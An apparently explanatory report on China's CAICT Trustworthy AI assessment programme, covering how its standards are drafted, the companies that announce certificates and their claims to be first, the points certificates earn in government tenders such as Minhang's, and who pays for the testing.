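# Companies that take CAICT's trustworthy AI assessments, and why they do

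## What CAICT assesses and how a company obtains a certificate

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a public research institute in Beijing, directly under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It dates from 1957 and originally worked on telecoms. It now also tests artificial intelligence products, including language models, tutoring assistants, cloud platforms and training datasets. Companies volunteer for these tests. If a product meets a written standard, CAICT issues a certificate, which the company can use in its publicity. The main programme is called 可信AI, which English-language sources translate as "Trustworthy AI" or "Trusted AI".

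CAICT works closely with a regulator but is not one itself. Matt Sheehan, in MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021), described it as an influential think tank that often represents the ministry's position. In its service catalogue, *产品服务导册* (2021), CAICT says it has taken a leading part in drafting 17 national-level and 112 ministerial policy documents since 2013. It also offers consulting and testing to governments and companies in the catalogue. A company that comes for a test is therefore dealing with an institute that also advises the ministry. A commercial laboratory cannot offer that connection, though its value is uncertain.

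CAICT brings companies in through China's AI industry alliance, AIIA. CAICT's AI institute runs the alliance, according to a report by the Shanghai outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), *中国信通院人工智能研究所：个别机构假借名义开展AI数据质量评估技术服务* (2026). CAICT's Zhang (2019) reported 471 members and ten working groups in the conference slides *Standardization on AI and Big in China*. Four government bodies guided the alliance at the time: MIIT, the science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planner) and the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator).

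Sheehan dates the first official "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" to April 2021, when CAICT called on Chinese AI companies to submit their products. However, Zhang's slides from two years earlier list ongoing evaluations of smart speakers, machine translation, speech synthesis and face recognition. It is unclear how many AI products CAICT has assessed since. Its July 2021 catalogue offers trustworthy AI assessment but gives no total, though the programme was only three months old at the time. Zhang's figures for CAICT's older testing of big-data software, which rise from 5 in 2015 to 76 in 2018, give a rough sense of scale.

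### From a draft standard to a certificate

An assessment begins with a standard, which can belong to one of several tiers. An alliance standard needs only agreement within AIIA, while an industry standard needs MIIT's approval. CAICT often leads the drafting of industry standards too. By the end of August 2026, MIIT had approved a CAICT-led series for platforms that developers use to prepare data and to train and run large models. Four of the standards were due to take effect on 1 November. According to a brief in the National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), *中国信通院牵头的大模型平台系列行业标准发布* (2026), the standards are meant to guide both those who choose a platform and those who build one.

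Companies help write the standards. Zhang named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com and Xiaomi as contributors to the smart-speaker standard. According to 每日经济新闻, CAICT was looking in March 2026 for organisations to help draft a standard on the trustworthiness of "Claw" agents, a kind of AI assistant. Involving developers makes sense because they know what their products do and where they break, but it also gives companies a say in the tests they will take. A standard based on consensus among vendors is unlikely to contain many requirements that most of them would fail. Zhang was fairly open about the commercial side, listing "Show Power of Vendors" next to "Build Trust for Consumers" in the slides.

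Once CAICT has a standard, it opens a round of assessments and invites companies to register. The 2026 call for AI safety and security assessments follows the usual sequence. Jeff Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, summarised the call in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Companies register their models, the tests run in June and July, and CAICT then issues certificates and publicises results. The call has five categories, and Ding picked out a test from each.

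| Category | Example of a test | What is under test |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety/security | Safety of coding models | The model itself |
| Platform safety/security | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models | The developer's tools |
| Application safety/security | Safety of AI smartphones | A finished product |
| AI-empowered safety/security | Automation of security work by AI agents | AI as a tool for defenders |
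| Infrastructure safety/security | "AI coding autonomy rate" | Unclear from the name |

The term "safety/security" reflects the Chinese 安全 (*anquan*), which CSET's translation *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) notes covers both accidents and deliberate attacks. This broad meaning allows one call to cover different kinds of assessment. An agent that does well in the fourth category has shown that it can do useful work for a security team, but not that it would refuse a harmful request. The "autonomy rate" in the fifth category could mean how much code an AI writes unaided or how much of a product's code is home-grown, which are largely unrelated.

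Smaller rounds follow the same pattern, but less formally. In 2026 CAICT's Terminal Labs, part of its CTTL family of testing laboratories, sought a first batch of participants for an assessment of AI platforms for marketing and customer service. The notice named the published standard, T/CCSA 737-2025, and listed the parts the assessment would focus on, including technical architecture, recommendation functions, interfaces and data security. A joint group from the communications standards and advertising associations had written the standard. The assessment was open to organisations that had already built such a platform or a related one, such as an automated calling system. They had to register by 30 June by scanning a QR code and filling in a form.

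The stage between registration and certificate is the least visible. CAICT's fullest recent description of it concerns datasets and came from a fraud warning. On 19 November 2026, its AI institute announced that outsiders were using CAICT's name to sell assessments of AI data quality, some on the pretext of helping clients get permits to send data abroad. CAICT had authorised nobody to do this. In the genuine service, 澎湃新闻 reported, CAICT scores the dataset against a national and an industry standard, analyses its faults and suggests improvements. This takes a month to a month and a half on average. The client receives an independent report. CAICT promises no particular result and does not arrange official permits.

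The assessor also advises clients on how to improve, which is useful to them and makes the exercise look more like a technical review than an inspection. The timetable and the advice are part of the dataset service, and other rounds may well differ. The Terminal Labs' newest call, which opened in October 2026, covers how applicants handle high-risk cases in their actual business, which a bench test of software would miss.

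### Schemes that press reports run together

Press reports tend to compress all this into "passed CAICT's assessment" or "certified by CAICT". At least four schemes sit behind such phrases.

Trustworthy AI assessments are the broadest. Many of the standards that now carry the label measure something other than safety, although both the name and the white paper that CAICT published with a JD.com research lab in 2021 suggest a safety test. Sheehan's translation of the white paper gives five characteristics of trustworthy AI: reliable and controllable, transparent and explainable, data protection, clear responsibility, and diversity and inclusiveness. In June 2026, by contrast, CAICT was assessing the quality of "token services", in which a cloud company runs a model and charges customers by the token, the small unit of text that models process. 证券时报's *华为云通过中国信通院“可信AI-Token服务质量评估* (2026), a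 Securities Times brief, lists trustworthiness as one of six dimensions, alongside five that any buyer of a cloud service would want to know about (the models on offer, performance, operations, user experience and billing).

The standard for educational agents has a similar balance. According to TAL, a tutoring company whose product passed in August 2025, it has three domains, six sub-domains and more than twenty items. The domains are capability (such as answering questions, memory and planning), richness of scenarios, and maturity of the application. One of the six sub-domains is security, which includes compliance and privacy. Psychological counselling is listed under richness rather than security, as one of the scenarios assessors use to judge a product's range of uses.

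Trusted Cloud is a separate, older set of CAICT assessments. China Telecom's cloud business has taken part since 2013, and by August 2018 CAICT was announcing the tenth batch of services to pass, according to 天翼云 (2018). The scheme covers cloud services and the companies that run them, with special assessments for operations, cloud server security and data protection. A cloud provider that also sells AI may hold certificates from both sets of assessments and list them together in its publicity. A Trusted Cloud rating from before the AI programme began is not an assessment of a language model.

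The Terminal Labs (CTTL) run assessment rounds and issue certificates in their own name, often for narrow commercial services. *中国信通院启动首批 “生成式引擎优化（GEO）服务能力”评估* (第一财经, 2026) reports an October 2026 call for providers of generative engine optimisation, the business of getting a client's material into the answers of AI chatbots. The labs check whether the information is true and where it comes from, whether AI-made content is labelled, and how the provider handles promises about results. These consumer protection checks are sensible in a trade with obvious room for abuse, but they cover the conduct of the service company and don't assess the behaviour of the underlying model.

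The fourth scheme is the AI safety benchmark, which CAICT launched in April 2024 with safety as its stated subject. ChinAI traces the 2026 call to this benchmark. The first round, in 2024, included attacks such as prompt injection, which uses hidden or hostile text to try to make a model ignore its instructions. CAICT kept safety testing separate from the Trustworthy AI label even before the benchmark existed. The 2021 catalogue lists "AI security testing" under digital security, about twenty pages away from trustworthy AI assessment.

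The schemes also grade differently. TAL's product received a "4+", which the company describes as the highest level in the industry. TAL does not explain the scale, so this could mean the top grade or the best grade anyone had received so far. As the Securities Times describes it, the token assessment gives a pass, and the service met the requirements in all six dimensions. Trusted Cloud grades have included "3A" for a provider's credit and "five-star+" for its pools of computing resources. In its safety tests of coding models, CAICT rates risk as "controllable", low, medium or high. These grades do not share a scale, so a 4+ for a tutoring assistant is not a substitute for a low-risk rating, and a level means little without the name and version of the standard behind it.

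### Certificate, certification and filing

Companies writing in English often call the outcome a "certification". CAICT's 2021 catalogue lists the AI entries under the general heading "testing and certification" (检测认证), but the service itself is called "trustworthy AI assessment and testing" (可信人工智能评估测试). CAICT reserves the word "certification" (认证) for other services, which are the compulsory CCC mark that certain products need for sale in China and schemes for communications products, management systems and data centres. The catalogue is a sales document, so it cannot settle the legal standing of every document that CAICT's laboratories issue. Still, "assessment" is the accurate word for the AI scheme, and "CAICT-certified" does not necessarily mean anything like the CCC mark.

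A certificate also does not replace filing, the registration with the internet regulator that China requires of generative AI services open to the public. Mercedes-Benz went through this process for its in-car assistant in 2025. The city of Beijing recommended the model, and then several national authorities, including the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, reviewed it before it could operate, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025).

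The filing also differs in substance. It is supported by a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which has been in force since 1 November 2025 and deals mostly with content. In CSET's translation, a developer must reject any data source in which more than 5 percent of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". At least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed types of risk. The model must refuse questions plainly meant to draw out illegal content and answer all others, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse everything. None of these requirements rewards a faster service or a wider range of uses. CAICT is not listed among the some forty organisations that drafted the standard, but it could test against it, because the standard is also offered as a reference for third-party evaluators.

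A public chatbot must be filed but does not need a CAICT certificate. Training datasets and in-house development platforms can earn a certificate even though they need no filing, because they are not services to the public. By January 2026 Beijing had more than 200 filed models, 30 percent of the national total according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026), which implies about 670 nationwide. With that many models past the same threshold, filing does little to set one supplier apart from another, whereas a certificate that states a level at least appears to do so.

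## Who has taken part, and how they announce it

Companies that have announced CAICT certificates include AI developers, a bank and a supplier of power-grid equipment. The table lists eleven cases from 2023 to 2026. They come from what companies, news outlets and CAICT chose to publish, so they show what kinds of company take part but not how many.

| Company | Product and test | Date | Result | Distinction claimed |
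|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qihoo 360 (AI developer) | 360GPT-S2-V8: basic language-model abilities | June 2023 | Pass | First |
| SenseTime (AI developer) | SenseNova: multimodal models | 2025 | Level 4+ | First, highest |
| Unisound (AI developer) | Shouya Claw: security of "Claw" agents | July 2026 | Pass | First batch |
| AISpeech (speech technology) | CUI platform V28: coordination of cloud, model, chip and application | July 2026 | Pass | First batch |
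| Tianyi Cloud (China Telecom) | Xirang all-in-one machine: three tests | March 2025 | Pass in all three | First batch |
| Huawei Cloud | Model service: quality of token services | June 2026 | Pass | None |
| DingTalk (workplace software) | AI Assistant: AI in business software | December 2024 | "Advanced" | Highest, only |
| TAL (tutoring) | Tutoring assistant: educational agents | August 2025 | Level 4+ | Highest |
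| Autohome (car website) | Cangjie: models for car-service platforms | Undated | Pass | First |
| NARI (State Grid) | Ruizhi: cybersecurity abilities | March 2026 | Pass | First in the energy industry |
| CITIC aiBank (bank) | Orange platform: security of enterprise agents | July 2026 | Pass | Only one in the first batch |

### AI developers, cloud providers and software companies

Qihoo 360, best known in China for its security software and browser, was the first company to have a large language model pass a CAICT test. TechNode reported that the model passed on 12 June 2023 and listed ten criteria: writing, multi-turn conversation, coding, logic and reasoning, answering knowledge questions, reading comprehension, classifying text, translation, rewriting, and making images from text. None of them concerns harmful requests. 360 passed before Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek, which all had models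 of their own and held vice-chair posts in CAICT's language-model working group. 360 may have had a better model or just applied earlier, and TechNode gave no scores that would show which.

SenseTime's result came from a later test, for models that handle images, audio and video as well as text. CAICT launched it in January 2025, with a standard that more than 60 organisations helped draft. According to SenseTime's *A First in China*, the test has over 30 indicators in four modules: core capabilities, comprehension, generation and "specialized testing", which the company does not explain. SenseTime describes Level 4+ as the highest rating and says SenseNova was the first model in China to get it. It also presents the result as a foundation for trusted AI, but the strengths it lists are things like converting between text and images, and ease of use.

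China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud regularly takes part. Besides its Trusted Cloud assessments, 天翼云 (2024) listed seven results from a single CAICT-run conference that September. One was for using large models to write official documents. Most of the others concerned cloud computing, including the performance of cloud servers built on domestic technology. Tianyi Cloud also won nine prizes for digital transformation projects at the same conference.

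In March 2025 the company put its Xirang all-in-one machine through three tests. The machine is a server with AI models and software already installed, for customers who want to keep their data on their own premises. The tests covered the technical capability of lightweight machines, the functions and performance of machines that both train and run models, and complete computing packages for large models. 天翼云 (2025) said it was among the first cloud providers to pass them, and used the announcement to promote a version of the machine that runs models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

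The market for these machines helps explain why a supplier would want three certificates for one machine. CAICT counted nearly 100 vendors in its *大模型一体机应用研究报告* (2025), and 89.4 percent of those it surveyed installed open-source models. If most vendors can offer DeepSeek or something similar, the model no longer sets a machine apart, but a certificate still might. A careful buyer may not give it much weight, though. In the report's six-step buying guide, CAICT tells customers to compare products and then try them on their own data. None of the steps involves certificates, although CAICT says elsewhere in the report that it is developing standards and tests to help buyers choose.

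It is unclear whether China Mobile and China Unicom, the other two big state telecoms operators, hold AI certificates. CAICT names China Mobile as a supplier of software and applications for all-in-one machines, so China Mobile at least sells in a market where CAICT tests products.

DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app, took a test of how well AI works inside business software. The test has 95 items in six areas: integration, AI services, scalability, security and compliance, usability, and operation and maintenance. DingTalk reported that its assistant had reached the top level in all six. A customer who sees only the word "Advanced" cannot tell how much security contributed to the result.

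### Industry users and banks

Some participants are not conventional technology suppliers. Autohome runs a website for car buyers, and its Cangjie model was the first to receive a certificate under CTTL's method for car-service platforms. In CAICT's *CTTL issued the first LLM capability evaluation certificate for automotive service platform*, CTTL argued that general benchmarks do not cover what car buyers need. Its method therefore adds knowledge of the field, multimodal ability, and security and compliance to the usual general tests. This is reasonable, since a model can converse fluently and still get a car's specifications wrong. But CAICT published no scores, so outsiders know little more than that Cangjie met the requirements.

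The energy case is NARI, a State Grid subsidiary that supplies equipment and software for power grids. The details are less certain here because the only account is GMT8press' *State Grid Nanrui Ruizhi Security Large Model passed the security large model* (2026), a brief whose English looks like machine translation. Its headline credits State Grid and CAICT, but its text credits "China Electric South Grid" and "China Telecom's Tair lab". The lab is almost certainly CTTL, whose Chinese name is 泰尔 (Taier).

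If the rest of the brief is right, the test covered more than 20 abilities, including detecting malicious traffic, malicious emails and attacks on websites, and some tasks were specific to the power industry. These are all defensive uses of AI, and the brief lists no test of whether the model itself resists manipulation.

CITIC aiBank, an online bank set up by China CITIC Bank and Baidu, is the one bank with a confirmed certificate. Its Orange platform runs AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. The test is also one of the few in the table that is mainly about security. According to 中金在线's *从“会回答”走向“会执行”，中信百信银行Orange智能体平台构建企业级安全底座* (2026), the platform met requirements in six areas:

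- identity and access control
- data protection
- the security of the agent's behaviour
- the security of its knowledge base
- the trustworthiness of its "Skills" (add-on abilities)
- auditing and compliance

These are sensible things to check before a bank connects an agent to its lending or fraud systems. The platform runs agents in two isolated environments and has control points at key stages, where it can check permissions, data and calls to outside tools. The article gives no results from attempts to break these defences. The standard, Q/KXY CS108-2026, has the "Q" prefix that China uses for enterprise standards, which an organisation can issue by itself.

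Industrial Bank (CIB) has taken part differently, by helping to write a standard. CIB's *China’s First Standard for Large Models in the Banking Industry Released* (2024) describes the bank as a core co-author of a CAICT standard for uses such as customer service, fraud prevention and auditing. CIB paid special attention to running models on a bank's own systems and to personalised services. It already had its own model, ChatCIB, with assistants for tasks such as investment research, report writing and coding, so it was helping to set criteria for products like its own.

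CIB did not mention a certificate for ChatCIB, but it could still announce a first because the standard was the first of its kind in China. One certificate and one co-authored standard are little evidence about banks in general. Banks may have less use for certificates than cloud companies do, since they mostly build AI for their own staff and customers and do not have to sell it to other businesses.

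### Why there are so many firsts

Ten of the eleven cases in the table include a claim to distinction. Four products were "first", three were in a "first batch", three got the "highest" level and two were the "only" one to pass (SenseTime and DingTalk each made two claims). The 证券时报 brief on Huawei Cloud's pass makes no such claim. The sample probably exaggerates how common these claims are, because the first company to pass a test is more newsworthy than a later one.

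Companies can easily claim a first because CAICT keeps adding tests, and every new test has a first product to pass it, whatever its quality. Autohome got its first as soon as CTTL put the car-service method into use, and CAICT also publicised it as a first. At the end of the announcement, CTTL invited more automotive companies to take part and gave a contact address, so the publicity promoted its new test as well as Autohome.

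"First batch" is an even easier claim to make, because any number of companies can share it. On 8 July 2026, CAICT and the Internet Society of China held a forum on AI agents in Beijing, where Unisound received what it called three important results. 千龙网's *中国信通院首批智能体评估成果发布，云知声三项成果入选* (2026) describes them. Shouya Claw passed the security test in the table. A tool for reviewing technical documents completed a "trusted assessment registration". To explain this registration, Unisound described the tool's uses and how customers can install it, but did not mention a score. The third result was membership of an open-source community for agents.

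第一财经 reported that at the same forum CAICT launched a programme to verify three kinds of agent system, including agent operating systems, and had already begun trials with a first batch of companies. The event produced at least three first batches, for the security test, the community and the trials. Only the security test batch involved passing a test.

Narrow tests also make it easier for a company to be the "only" one to pass. CITIC aiBank claims to be the only participant in the first batch to pass the assessment of enterprise agent security. Unisound passed an assessment of enterprise *Claw-type* agent security, apparently in the same set of results. Both claims can be true if CAICT treats these as separate tests, but a customer who reads both announcements could easily conclude that one of the companies is wrong. DingTalk made its "only" claim when CAICT had just published the first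 round of results, so the claim would stop being true once another product passed.

AISpeech's certificate may be the narrowest. The company's platform lets developers add voice control to chips, and the test checks whether cloud, model, chip and application work together. As AISpeech points out in 中华网's *再获权威认证！思必驰成为首批通过云模芯用协同功能检验的企业* (2026), the outline of China's 15th Five-Year Plan calls for coordination between the same four. In June 2026 AISpeech joined a CAICT-led group promoting this coordination, and it had its certificate by the end of July. It can now advertise a voice-chip tool as a contribution to national strategy, which would be hard to do with an ordinary test of speed or accuracy. The article appeared in the portal's business-news column, with a disclaimer that it should not be treated as a basis for buying or selling.

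These announcements are good evidence that companies use certificates for marketing, but weaker evidence that they take the tests for that reason. Announcing a pass takes little effort, so even a company that came for the technical review would probably publish the result. A company that wanted only the review might say nothing, and then it would not appear in the table. Relying on announcements may therefore exaggerate the importance of marketing as a motive.

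Some of the cases are still hard to explain without a marketing motive. Three certificates for one machine look more like sales material than a response to three separate needs for technical advice, particularly when the announcement goes on to promote the DeepSeek version. DingTalk's announcement likewise combines the test result with an industry award, a figure of 2.2 million business users and the names of well-known customers. CITIC aiBank's case is less clear because, although its article is also promotional, a bank has its own reasons to want the security of its agents checked.

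### What companies do not announce

No company in this sample announced that it had failed, withdrawn, or received a lower level than it wanted, and none said how many others had applied. Without that number, the claims are hard to interpret. CITIC aiBank's claim to be the only one to pass would be impressive if nine other applicants had failed, but would show nothing about the quality of its platform if nobody else had applied. Similarly, a 4+ means much more if most participants get a 3 than if nearly all of them get a 4+.

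The size of the market does not show how many companies applied. CAICT counted nearly 100 vendors of all-in-one machines, but it did not list which had taken its tests or which had passed. It is therefore unclear whether Tianyi Cloud's first batch had three companies or thirty.

Announcements also go out of date. 360's certificate was for a particular version of a model in June 2023, and AISpeech's is for version 28 of its platform. Both companies can keep citing these certificates after the product has changed, and a reader would notice only by checking the version number.

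## What a certificate is worth in tenders and with government

Tenders show a certificate's value more clearly than publicity does. Public buyers in China often mark bids out of 100, with some points for price and the rest for things like technical quality and experience. When Shanghai's Minhang district invited bids in February 2026 for a platform on which its departments could use large AI models, it offered up to 4 of the 100 points for CAICT certificates.

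### Four points in Minhang

The Minhang procurement centre's tender document, *闵行区大模型应用能力支撑平台建设项目* (2026), set a budget and maximum price of 18,469,700 yuan. The winner had to supply hardware and software, including five AI servers with at least eight Chinese-made accelerator cards each. The scoring set aside 10 points for one piece of software, used to manage models from several developers, based on the technical ability of the software and its maker.

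| What the bidder had to show | Points |
|---|---|
| The maker leads or helps to run an AI or big-data laboratory | 2 |
| The software reached level 4 or above in CAICT's assessment of model development | 2 |
| The software reached level 4 or above in CAICT's assessment of generative AI product capability | 2 |
| The maker holds relevant AI patents | 1 for every ten, up to 4 |

Software at level 3 earned nothing, and a 4+ earned no more than a 4. This gives companies a practical reason, beyond publicity, to care about levels. The clause set no age limit for certificates, although past contracts counted only if they dated from 2023 or later.

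Four points is a modest share of the total, but earning four elsewhere took quite a lot, such as presenting four earlier AI contracts or putting four engineers with a certificate in large models on the team. A bidder that failed two of the twelve key technical requirements lost four points. A good design for the platform's security module earned only one point. That comparison is slightly unfair to Minhang, because the winner had to deliver security controls whatever its score. Still, judging by their titles, neither of the two CAICT tests is mainly about safety.

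Minhang relied heavily on credentials in general. Professional certificates held by the project team could earn up to 12 points, three times as many as the CAICT certificates. The district asked for no demonstration or sample, so the evaluators had to judge the software from documents. An outside test is more useful to them than to a buyer who could try the product first.

### How much extra a bidder could charge

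Minhang gave the lowest valid bid 10 points for price. Every other bid received 10 × (lowest bid ÷ that bid), so a bid at twice the lowest price would get 5 points.

Suppose one bidder offers software with neither certificate and bids the lowest price, L. A second bidder offers software with both certificates at a higher price, P. If they score the same on everything else, they tie when:

10 × (L ÷ P) + 4 = 10

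This gives P = L ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67 × L. A bidder with both certificates could ask for the full budget and tie with a rival asking for about 11.08 million yuan, some 7.39 million less. Minhang breaks ties in favour of the lower price, so the bidder with both certificates would have to bid less than 1.67 times the rival's price to win. With only one certificate, the limit would be 1.25 times.

The advantage is smaller against a small company. Minhang takes 10 percent off the prices of small and micro businesses before it calculates their price scores. If only the cheaper bidder qualified for this discount, the limit would fall from 1.67 to 1.5 times the cheaper bid. At equal prices, the discount is worth 1 point, while the two certificates are worth 4.

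The 1.67 figure is high mainly because price counts for so few points. If price were worth 20 points, 4 points for certificates would let a bidder charge up to 1.25 times as much as its rival. If price were worth 30, the limit would be about 1.15 times. Any other 4 points in the Minhang tender, including those for past contracts, have the same effect, so the calculation doesn't show that the district places a special value on CAICT's opinion.

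Real bidders are also unlikely to score the same on everything else. If every serious bidder offers software with both certificates, none can charge extra for it. A software maker would still have a good reason to get the certificates, because going without would put its customers 4 points behind. The tender document was written before the bids, so it cannot show whether the points affected who won.

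### Why the incentive reaches software makers

The certificates are for the software, and its maker had to stamp the proof, but the bidder could be another company, such as a systems integrator, which combines other firms' products into a working system. This is an exception to Minhang's general rule that the qualifications, honours and company certificates in a bid must belong to the bidder.

Integrators are likely to be important in a project like this. Minhang did not accept joint bids, so one company had to take responsibility for the servers, storage, network equipment and software. A software maker without its own hardware business could take part through an integrator, but Minhang required a letter from the maker authorising the integrator to offer its product.

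An integrator choosing between two similar products would then have a reason to prefer the one with certificates. A maker without certificates could lose sales even if it never bids for a government contract itself. A maker can also use the same certificates in many bids, so even a small advantage in each could justify the effort of taking the tests.

This helps to explain why a company would want a certificate that few ordinary customers understand. An integrator's sales team can match a platform's level 4 rating to a line in a scoring table. However, the Minhang clause covers only two assessments, so it gives companies no direct reason to take CAICT's tests of tutoring assistants, voice-chip tools or token services.

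### What other buyers ask for

Three other tenders gave no points for CAICT certificates. The closest comparison is a tender from Putuo, another Shanghai district, which sought bids in the same month for a similar government platform, with the work split into software and hardware (Putuo procurement centre, 2026, *普陀区政务大模型综合管理服务平台建设项目*). The other two were for an AI teaching platform at Tsinghua University's affiliated high school (Tsinghua University, 2025, *清华大学附属中学人工智能多元教育平台开发及运维服务*) and a Chongqing University Press system for tasks such as writing test questions and checking manuscripts (Chongqing University Press, 2025, *重庆大学出版社 AI 赋能出版系统建设项目*).

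| Buyer | Date | Budget or ceiling (million yuan) | Points for price | Points for CAICT certificates | Points for past contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minhang district | February 2026 | 18.47 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Putuo district, software | February 2026 | 5.73 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Putuo district, hardware | February 2026 | 13.26 | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| Tsinghua University High School | November 2025 | 3.00 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
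| Chongqing University Press | July 2025 | 0.50 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Four tenders are too few to show how common CAICT clauses are, and none of these buyers is a bank or a telecoms operator. Minhang probably chose its clause itself. A citywide rule is an unlikely explanation, given the contrast with Putuo, a district in the same city that had a similar budget for a similar platform.

Putuo also did not use a demonstration or a sample, and its evaluators mostly scored the bidders' written plans. A buyer can therefore judge software on paper without using CAICT's results. For the ready-made software that departments would use to build AI applications, Putuo asked for a penetration test report, which records an attempt to break into a system. It also asked for reports under SOC 2, an American framework for auditing how service companies protect data. Both are closer to a security check than either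 assessment in Minhang's scoring table.

Tsinghua was more flexible about proof. It gave 38 points for 19 important technical requirements and generally accepted any one of several kinds of evidence, including a product manual, screenshots or a test report with the CMA mark used by accredited Chinese laboratories. A laboratory report therefore earned a bidder no more points than a suitable screenshot. For some functions, Tsinghua also asked for a demonstration video.

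Chongqing University Press gave experience as much weight as price. A bidder received 5 points for each AI project it had done in publishing over the previous three years, up to 20 points. A new company with excellent test results would have started well behind an established supplier.

A CAICT certificate might still help a bidder when the scoring table does not mention it. Putuo's evaluators could use their judgement to award up to 5 points for the software's performance and quality and up to 6 for the bidder's overall strength. A bidder could attach a certificate to try to raise either score, but any benefit would be hard to detect because it would be part of a broader score.

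### What procurement rules say about certificates

Chinese procurement rules give some certificates a formal role. According to Putuo's tender, public buyers must choose certified products in some energy-saving categories. They give preference to certified products in others, and to products with an environmental certificate. Under the rules Tsinghua applies, certain network security products need certification or testing by a qualified body. A CAICT assessment of an AI platform is not one of these certificates, and it earned points in Minhang because the district included it in the scoring table.

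That choice matters because evaluators cannot add criteria later. Tsinghua tells bidders that evaluators cannot use a standard missing from the tender document. A company with a CAICT certificate therefore does not automatically get extra points, even from a government buyer.

Suppliers can challenge a clause they think harms their interests. In Putuo, they have seven working days after downloading the tender document to object in writing, and the procurement centre has seven working days to reply. The finance ministry also has rules for formal complaints.

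A supplier could object that Minhang's clause names CAICT's assessments and accepts no equivalent. If two products performed equally well, only the one with CAICT certificates would get the points. Minhang could reply that the tests cover the software it is buying, which makes them more relevant than a general award to the bidder. Both arguments are reasonable. If Minhang accepted comparable tests from other laboratories, it would answer much of the objection and still give evaluators some outside evidence.

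### Whether certificates help with regulators

Companies may also hope that a certificate will improve their relations with government. Taking a test at least brings them into contact with an institute that advises MIIT. The Minhang clause shows that at least one local government trusts CAICT's results enough to use them in spending decisions. But that government was acting as a customer, and a regulator might treat the same certificate differently.

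Helping to write standards is a more direct way to gain influence. A company that helps draft a test may affect what a product needs to reach level 4, and a district may later give points for that level when awarding public contracts. This gives companies a good reason to join CAICT's groups.

Any one company probably has limited influence, though, when dozens of organisations share the drafting, as they did for SenseTime's test. A senior post in a working group doesn't guarantee an early certificate either, since Qihoo 360 passed before three vice-chairs did. A company can also help to write a standard without announcing a certificate, as Industrial Bank did. A company interested mainly in policy may get more from joining a standards group than from taking a test.

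MIIT's 2026 approval of the CAICT-led platform standards could make the tests more valuable. The standards cover platforms much like Minhang's. Buyers can now cite them, and some may ask suppliers to prove that they comply. CAICT would be an obvious place to get that proof. This is still a prediction. Minhang published its tender months before the approval was reported, and the standards guide buyers without requiring them to ask for a certificate.

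The fraud that CAICT warned about in November 2026 is limited evidence that some companies expect help with regulation. The sellers offered help with data-export permits, which makes sense as a sales pitch only if they thought potential clients would believe it. But the real CAICT service does not include such help.

For a public chatbot, the more pressing official demand is filing with the internet regulator, and a CAICT certificate does not replace that filing. Xuhui, another Shanghai district, has bought filing help for local companies, which suggests that officials there think filing is hard enough to justify spending public money on it. A company with limited time and staff would have good reason to file first and treat a certificate as optional.

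Government customers also have compulsory checks. Putuo's platform had to meet level three of China's network security protection scheme, and the district required reports from software, security and cryptography tests before it would accept the finished system. The supplier's data-labelling tools had to comply with China's interim measures on generative AI services, the rules that filing is based on. Bidders did not need a CAICT certificate to win the Putuo contract, but the winner had to pass these checks to complete the work.

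Certificates may matter more for products that don't need filing, such as platforms for an organisation's own staff. Buyers can't use filing to compare suppliers of these products, so they have more reason to look for another outside opinion. Minhang's platform, which was for government departments, is one such product.

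## Who pays for the testing, and what the results disclose

Companies that apply for a CAICT assessment probably pay for it, but it is unclear how much. CAICT's 2021 catalogue gives no price for trustworthy AI assessment and no figure for CAICT's income from testing. A few thousand yuan would mean little to Huawei or Alibaba, but a large fee could keep small developers out.

The catalogue does not establish that the applicant pays. It lists "commissioned testing" (委托测试) for edge computing, which implies a paying client, but the AI entry has no such wording. CAICT could also waive the fee for the first companies to take a new test, since it needs participants to launch one.

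CAICT also offers consulting on AI standards, technical research, policy and industrial planning, so a company could buy its advice and take its tests. It is unclear whether any company has done both, but an assessor with consulting clients could lose consulting work as well as test fees if it gives a harsh result.

### A city that paid for assessments

CAICT sells assessment work. In a contract dated December 2025, *柳州市中小企业数字化转型试点城市企业数字化水平评测及试点城市验收*, Liuzhou's industry bureau hired CAICT and a Guangzhou technology company to rate how well 435 local manufacturers use digital technology. The bureau agreed to pay 2,498,000 yuan for a year's work, which does not include AI certification.

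That comes to about 5,740 yuan per firm. The sum also covers training, travel, two staff based in the city, reports on the whole programme, and help when national officials come to evaluate it, so the price of one assessment is unknown. CAICT's share is also unknown, because the bureau pays the Guangzhou company that leads the project, and the company and CAICT decide how to split the money.

The lead company trains the firms, helps them rate themselves and visits them to collect evidence. CAICT then writes the reports, which include each firm's level. The assessors must check system logs and back-end data as well as interview people, so they do not rely only on what a firm says it uses.

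Because the city pays, a firm cannot pressure the assessors by threatening to take its money elsewhere. But the city has its own reasons to want good ratings. The contract requires the assessors to evaluate the firms scientifically and to ensure that the firms' progress meets the standards of the finance ministry and MIIT. Those two duties could clash if many firms were doing badly. CAICT would also be helping the city pass a review against standards set partly by MIIT, CAICT's parent ministry.

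The contract offers some protection against this by making the partners responsible for the accuracy of their results and letting the bureau charge a penalty of 10 percent of the contract price for substandard work they fail to correct. But the bureau decides whether the work is acceptable, so having a different payer changes the conflict of interest and may not remove it.

### When the tested company pays

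The usual worry about applicant-pays testing is that the assessor earns its money from the companies it judges, and fewer of them will apply if it is too strict. Even without bribery, this pressure can affect how demanding a standard is, how many levels it has, or how much time a company gets to fix faults before the final result.

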